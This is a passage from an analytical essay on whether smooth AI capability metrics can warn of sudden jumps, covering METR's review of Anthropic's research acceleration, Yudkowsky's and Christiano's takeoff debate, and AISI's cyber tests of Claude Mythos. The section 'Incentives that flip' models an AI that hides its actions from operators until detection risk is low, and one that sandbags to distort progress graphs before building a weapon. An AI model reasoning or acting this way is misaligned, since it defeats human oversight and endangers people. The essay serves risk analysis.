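Nobody could have made this forecast in early 2024, before the break. Someone who extended the old line of 8 points a year from April 2024 would have been about nine points too low by the time GPT-5 came out, more than a year of progress at the old rate. The new line may not have lasted long. Globaia gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, seven points above GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new line would have taken nearly six months to rise that far, so Fable 5.2 was about four months early, but one model is too few to tell whether progress has sped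 up again.

Critics question whether the ECI's units mean anything. *General capability*, an essay on the lack of a good Y-axis for AI capabilities, compares the index to IQ. The gap between IQ scores of 115 and 130 isn't the same increment of intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100, and the essay argues that modelling assumptions likewise determine the ECI's intervals. It also points out that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests depend partly on the systems they measure.

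The first objection is serious for anyone who reports a change of pace. If a different assumption stretched the upper part of the scale, a gain of 15 points there might equal a gain of 8 lower down. METR's horizon partly answers this objection, because its unit comes from human working time and it shows a similar acceleration. But the support it adds is limited, because both measures score many of the same models.

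### Anthropic's rule for an acceleration

Forecasters can avoid arguing afterwards about whether a trend broke by stating beforehand what would count as a break. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI itself.

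Early in 2026 Anthropic lacked a good way to measure how much AI was speeding up research. Its February risk report relied on internal tests of AI research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its case. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research.

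By the autumn Anthropic was estimating the speed-up from benchmark scores, by comparing the recent slope of the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, with the earlier slope. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report published with the model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to about 1.7 times.

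Four METR researchers then examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published their report on November 5, 2026. They found that the company's models had gained about 15 points a year on the AECI before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, although it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

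| How the speed-up is estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5's system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, also adding other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| The part due to AI, if that is 80% of the gain | 1.7 to 1.8 |

It is unclear from these numbers whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR's central estimates fall slightly short if AI alone must double the pace, but just reach the threshold if the pace must double mainly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating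 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a separate report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up since. Other companies' models lower the estimate to 1.4, and Globaia reports that METR saw two possible reasons. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its rapid rise was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

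A break at October 2025 also can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, plus one extra jump of 14 points in April 2026. It gains 29 points from October 2025 to October 2026, so an analyst who puts the break in October 2025 reports that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. An analyst who puts it in May 2026, just after the jump, finds that progress is continuing at its old rate. Thezvi notes that the publicly released models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit it. Globaia cites a group of writers who think a one-time jump still fits the data as well as a feedback loop does. One year of scores therefore can't show whether an acceleration is "sustained", as Anthropic's rule requires.

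Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it would help competitors go faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report was missing too much, and Cotra herself called for far more concrete evidence. METR did at least publish the estimate of 1.4 alongside the one of 1.9. In informal polls, employees thought Anthropic's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

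Some forecasters had made predictions beforehand, and most were too low. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Three months before the report, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance, according to Globaia. All six of the group's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi asked why anyone should be so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph when the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months.

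METR's findings resemble the pattern Christiano described in 2021, in which AI-driven progress starts near the human pace and then accelerates. Researchers at Anthropic still direct the work, and AI mostly assists them. If that assistance has added 70% or 80% to the pace of progress, slow self-improvement has arrived before fast self-improvement, as he predicted. Mother Jones quotes him as still seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Christiano is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

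### Revenue and perplexity

Christiano had also proposed measuring revenue, which seems to show an acceleration too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- or fourfold, made up a rising share of the total.

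Combined revenue can accelerate even if neither company's growth speeds up. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Whether AI revenue has accelerated therefore depends on whether one plots the companies together or separately. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the total.

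Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI also asked other companies to do the same and suggested using the results to pace AI development. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this is the smoothest of the measures discussed so far, and a company could set a target before a training run begins. But developers teach models to reason mainly after pretraining, by rewarding them for solving problems. If Epoch is right that this caused the acceleration of 2024, developers could have stayed within a limit on pretraining perplexity while the ECI's rate of growth nearly doubled.

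## Smooth scores and sudden changes in dangerous capability

A limit on perplexity would protect people only if dangerous abilities tracked it closely, and Yudkowsky didn't expect them to. He thought a measure of AI progress could improve steadily for years while strategically relevant capability, meaning an ability that changes who can do what to whom, stayed close to zero and then arrived all at once. For example, an AI that can complete 95% of the steps needed to steal a bank's money still can't steal any of it.

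He gave a human example in his 2021 comments on Christiano's essay. The attacks of September 11, 2001 didn't need an earlier attack in which somebody flew a small plane into a building and killed 100 people. He thought that even if there had been one, the world would have reacted to the two events completely differently.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. It starts at 0.1, and people can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. It reaches 24 after five years, 73 after six, and 219 after seven. At that rate it takes eight months to go from 70 to 145, a range that includes about 98% of people. Growth is steady on a logarithmic scale, so once researchers find the right metric, they can truthfully say that progress never changed pace, even during those eight months.

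IQ only ranks people against one another, so the example's assumption that an IQ of 200 is three times one of 66 has no clear meaning. Alexander does show that "smooth" and "sudden" can both accurately describe the same history. But showing that AI progress will follow this pattern requires explaining why a small gain in a score should make a large difference to what a system can do.

### A feedback threshold

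Christiano had argued that before anyone has an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that simple models of feedback don't work that way, and returned to the nuclear reactor. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. As long as *k* is below 1, one starting neutron leads to

total = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

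| *k* | Total neutrons per starting neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Yudkowsky himself compared *k* values of 0.999 and 1.001. The two points would be almost impossible to tell apart on a graph of *k*. But after 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would fall to about 45 at the lower value and grow to about 22 billion at the higher one.

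For an AI, *k* would be how much further improvement each unit of improvement allows it to find. Suppose *k* rises in a straight line by 0.03 a year. The total passes 10 more than three years before the threshold, 100 four months before it, and 1,000 twelve days before it. A plot of *k* would show nothing unusual, while a plot of the total would bend upwards years ahead, although most of the rise would come in the last few days. Feedback can therefore produce a very abrupt change, but people who measured the total would have some warning.

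The formula also doesn't determine how fast progress is once *k* is above 1. If *k* is 1.1 and each round of improvement takes three months, perhaps because it needs a new training run, the gain per round takes about 22 months to double. If each round takes a day, the gain doubles in about a week. Yudkowsky complained that when Christiano wrote "before", he meant five years before, not five days, without saying so. Which of them is right depends on how quickly *k* rises and how long a round takes, and nobody has measured either well.

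METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing we have to a measurement. If AI has multiplied the company's pace of progress by 1.7 or 1.8, and we treat that multiple as the total in the formula, *k* is a little over 0.4. This estimate is crude, and the multiple itself is uncertain. Globaia reports that METR itself says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Tasks that need every step

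Right-or-wrong marking can make steady improvement on a 30-token answer look sudden, and the same arithmetic applies to long jobs that a single mistake ruins. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how long a job a model can finish if it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake:

longest job at success rate *s* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

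A model that gets 90% of steps right can complete a task of nearly 7 steps half the time. At 99% it can complete a task of 69 steps half the time, and at 99.9% a task of 693 steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single step, so progress would seem to have almost stopped on a test made of short questions.

Real models don't have a constant error rate, so Sinha and colleagues also tested some. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model that got the first step right almost every time, failed more than half the time within 15 steps. Models made mistakes more often as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier errors made new ones more likely.

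Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness. GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, could do 432. Two leading models of the same year differed almost fivefold on a task made of trivially easy steps.

Still, compounding alone makes a change steep, not instantaneous. If a job has 32 steps and developers keep halving the error rate per step, starting from 10%, the chance of finishing rises from 3% to 19%, 44% and then 67%. If each halving takes eight months, models need two years to go from nearly always failing to succeeding two times in three. The change would be sudden only if the halvings came very quickly, or if one step blocked every attempt until a model learned to do it.

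### Incentives that flip

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI with aims of its own might change its behaviour abruptly while its abilities grew smoothly. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing, to avoid being caught, but would act once it could hide everything.

Suppose such a system gains 1 unit by acting unnoticed and loses 50 if its operators notice. Acting has a positive expected value only if the chance of staying hidden is above 50 in 51, or about 98%. The expected value is −1.55 units at 95% and 0.49 units at 99%, so a rise of four percentage points is enough to move the system from never acting to acting.

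Yudkowsky doubted that earlier systems would give people much warning of this, because a system that partly understood its situation would avoid whatever its operators objected to, and they would conclude it was well behaved. Alexander describes a version in which the AI also distorts the graphs of progress. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it suspects it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year. People would see slower progress than there was, followed by a jump.

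This argument needs more assumptions than the other two. The AI has to have a goal that its operators would block, and it has to judge its chances of success accurately. If thousands of copies are running and their judgements vary, some will probably act too early and alert their operators. But if the assumptions hold, a better metric won't solve the problem, because the system has a reason to make any metric misleading.

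### Christiano's case for smooth usefulness

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a sudden change was the human species. Alexander points out that humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago. If we date evolutionary history from 500 million years ago and AI research from 1955, those seven million years are equivalent to about one year of AI research.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for making technology or doing science. Chimpanzees are bad at both because being good at them had never helped their ancestors much, so a simple change could make an enormous difference. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight.

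Unlike evolution, AI companies are trying to make useful systems, and if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will make it. Christiano therefore expected usefulness itself to rise smoothly. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a forum post about this argument, stresses that the argument depends on what developers aim for, not on how clever they are. Even developers with no more foresight than evolution would make gradual progress if they judged each system by its usefulness.

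Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI *might* differ from evolution. He argued that evolution had found a modest change to an ape's brain that opened up a vast range of abilities at once, so such changes exist, and researchers could stumble on one too.

Christiano also relied on his view that whatever the decisive system does, systems built years earlier could do nearly the same thing more slowly. The size of any jump depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it could have a major impact. He thought they usually build it somewhat before that point. In 2021 he thought Codex was impressive as a demonstration but not yet useful, and he expected each later version to be a little more valuable.

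But his argument has a gap for dangerous abilities. It predicts smooth progress in whatever developers are trying to improve, and Christiano wrote that the features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. AI companies mostly sell help with ordinary work such as writing software, and skill at hacking may come largely as a by-product. If so, a sudden rise in that skill would be consistent with Christiano's theory, but the theory would be little help in predicting the abilities people most need a warning about.

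### One model, several verdicts

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was a leap in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. The company gave organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits.

Whether Mythos was a jump depends on the measure. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in the May 2026 post *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He relied on a graph by Ramez Naam because Epoch had no official score for the model. Todd also reported that outside estimates put Mythos on the trend.

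Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* questions that graph. Naam had apparently asked an earlier Claude model to convert Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch's scale, and at least one of the older converted scores looks wrong. The post also warns that Anthropic may work harder on its internal benchmarks, which would make its version of the index flattering.

On that internal version, Anthropic estimated that Mythos was 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put the model about five months ahead of trend. The estimated speedup depends on which model starts the new trend. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it starts at Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos.

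Measures that cover only cybersecurity show a larger departure from the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

| Measure | How Mythos Preview did |
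|---|---|
| ECI, by Naam's conversion | close to trend |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | about 5 months ahead |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | about 7 months ahead |
| AISI's time horizon on cyber tasks | well ahead, by an amount too large to measure properly |
| AISI's 32-step simulated attack | first model to finish |

AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models. The table runs from the broadest measure to the narrowest, and the departure from trend grows as the measures narrow. This could be because a general index averages a sharp rise in one field with ordinary progress in many others, or because people tried narrower and narrower measures until they found a jump. AI Impacts wouldn't count even a thirteen-month departure as a trend break, since its threshold is ten years.

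Epoch AI explains that some people saw no advance over GPT-5.5 because they were often comparing it with an early version of Mythos, which was about as good. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks, and a test with no hard questions left can completely hide a jump in capability.

Epoch AI also separates two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. Mythos was clearly much better than its predecessors at exploiting known weaknesses, but it's less clear that it was much better at finding new ones. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching. On curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

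### Steps completed and attacks completed

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never reached the end. Mythos averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts.

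This is a 38% gain in steps completed, on a 32-step scale, but it is also a change from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores runs of the same exercise by how many of nine milestones the model passes.

The average number of steps doesn't measure how many attacks a model completed. If Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them, its other seven attempts averaged only about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. Most of the apparently gradual rise from 16 to 22 therefore comes from the three complete runs. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but complete no attacks, so it would pose a very different threat.

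Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would still have gone to Mythos about one time in ten. But later results make luck a poor explanation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, and the earlier Mythos had got stuck partway through.

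Epoch AI had to leave the Cooling Tower result, the most dramatic one, out of its cyber index. The index is a smooth measure based on the average share of steps completed, and AISI had published only the number of full completions.

Steps are more informative for forecasting because they show progress while every model is still failing, but completions matter more to somebody running a small company's network. The relevant success rate depends on who is using the model. Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and he is right for a business that wants dependable work. But an attacker who can retry unnoticed can manage with a much lower rate. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

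The exercise was easier than a real attack would usually be. AISI's networks had no defenders, and a model started with access to the network and wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

These results fit Christiano's view in some ways. Opus 4.6 was a recognisable precursor that could do about half of the same exercise. Two companies' models finished it within weeks of each other, as one would expect in a crowded field. Models also kept getting further as AISI let them use more tokens, up to 100 million per attempt, so Opus 4.6 might have finished too with enough tokens, which would fit his claim that an earlier system can do nearly the same thing, only less efficiently.

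But Christiano spoke of precursors arriving *years* earlier. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two months before it announced Mythos, and Opus 4.6 didn't finish in any of ten attempts at the largest budget AISI tried. AISI described Mythos's gains on short, separate exercises as "continued improvement" and those on multi-step attacks as "significant", a difference that compounding across steps would produce.

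### How much warning the trend gave

AISI had been tracking cyber ability since 2023. Its main trend is a time horizon like METR's, but measured on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model changed this only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded the trend, so a trend that doesn't depend heavily on any one past model can still fail to predict the next one.

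The size of the miss is uncertain. Doubling every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives about 40 minutes by early April. Mythos solved all six tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. The longest task was only 12 hours, so AISI couldn't find the length at which the model would start to fail. AISI also had timed results from only a few people on those six tasks.

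AISI had capped token use on these tasks at 2.5 million, a fortieth of what it allowed in the simulated attack. It set the cap to keep scores comparable over time, and said that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

So the trend predicted the direction of progress well but the timing poorly. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises. No model could do the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos solved 73% of them. Anyone following those results should have expected a model to finish the simulated attack before long. But anyone relying on the November estimate would have expected more time, and the February estimate was internal, so outsiders learned of it only after the two new models had overtaken it. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said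 that cyber abilities were advancing "much faster than we expected".

Some institutions did respond quickly. Anthropic had tested the model and arranged for defenders to use it before the public could. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models of this kind did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. AISI started work on harder exercises with active defences and urged companies to take basic precautions, such as installing updates promptly. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK body that advises organisations on such threats, published guidance on using AI to find vulnerabilities.

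Larger projects take longer. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* mentions that GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years. At AISI's February rate, there would be nearly thirteen doublings in that time, and even at the slower November rate there would be more than seven, though nobody should extrapolate the trend that far. This pace of government response is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of governments during Covid-19.

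### Thresholds chosen afterwards and thresholds written first

People who search for jumps afterwards can call whichever ability jumped strategically relevant, and they will usually have many to choose from. A 32-step exercise, for example, allows for 32 announcements that a model is the first to get past a given step, and more if people also count the first to do so half the time or at a given price. Models that improved at a steady rate would still produce all these firsts, so a model passing a new threshold is not by itself evidence of a jump.

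Some thresholds are harder to invent after the event. In the reactor, physics sets the threshold at *k* = 1. Finishing The Last Ones is a weaker case. AISI built the exercise with a definite end and scored earlier models on it before testing Mythos, so nobody chose the end point to make Mythos look impressive. It is less clear whether finishing means much outside the exercise. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch.

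OpenAI's cyber levels are a better example because the company set them before it had models that reached them. They are part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, and as Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

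OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High for cyber risk, a first for the company. About seven months later, *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, or about eight points in seven months. Astra's score was within about a point of that existing trend line.

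The index showed nothing unusual over those seven months. In the same period, OpenAI judged that its models had gone from the level that calls for serious precautions to the highest level in the policy. This is better evidence than Mythos that a smooth score can accompany an important change, because Epoch had defined the index and OpenAI had defined the levels before Astra existed.

Gradually improving models could also reach two capability levels seven months apart, so the timing isn't evidence that the underlying ability jumped. The levels also depend on judgement. OpenAI has to decide which systems count as well defended and how many are "many", and it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so the seven months partly reflect how cautious the company was in assigning each level. Even with Anthropic's nearly numerical threshold for accelerating research, people disagreed about whether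 the company had crossed it.

A capability level defined in advance is not a forecast either. OpenAI's policy describes what a Critical model could do but gives no date or benchmark score at which to expect one, so it makes no prediction that could be proved wrong.

A forecaster could turn such a level into a test by pairing it with a score. For instance, once AISI's exercises with active defenders are ready, the forecaster could publish the ECI score at which a model will first complete an exercise in at least half of its attempts, within a fixed budget. If several such forecasts were accurate to within two or three points, people could use the index as a warning. If models kept succeeding at scores ten points lower than forecast, or about nine months early at the current rate, the index would be of little use as a warning, even if it rose in a straight line.
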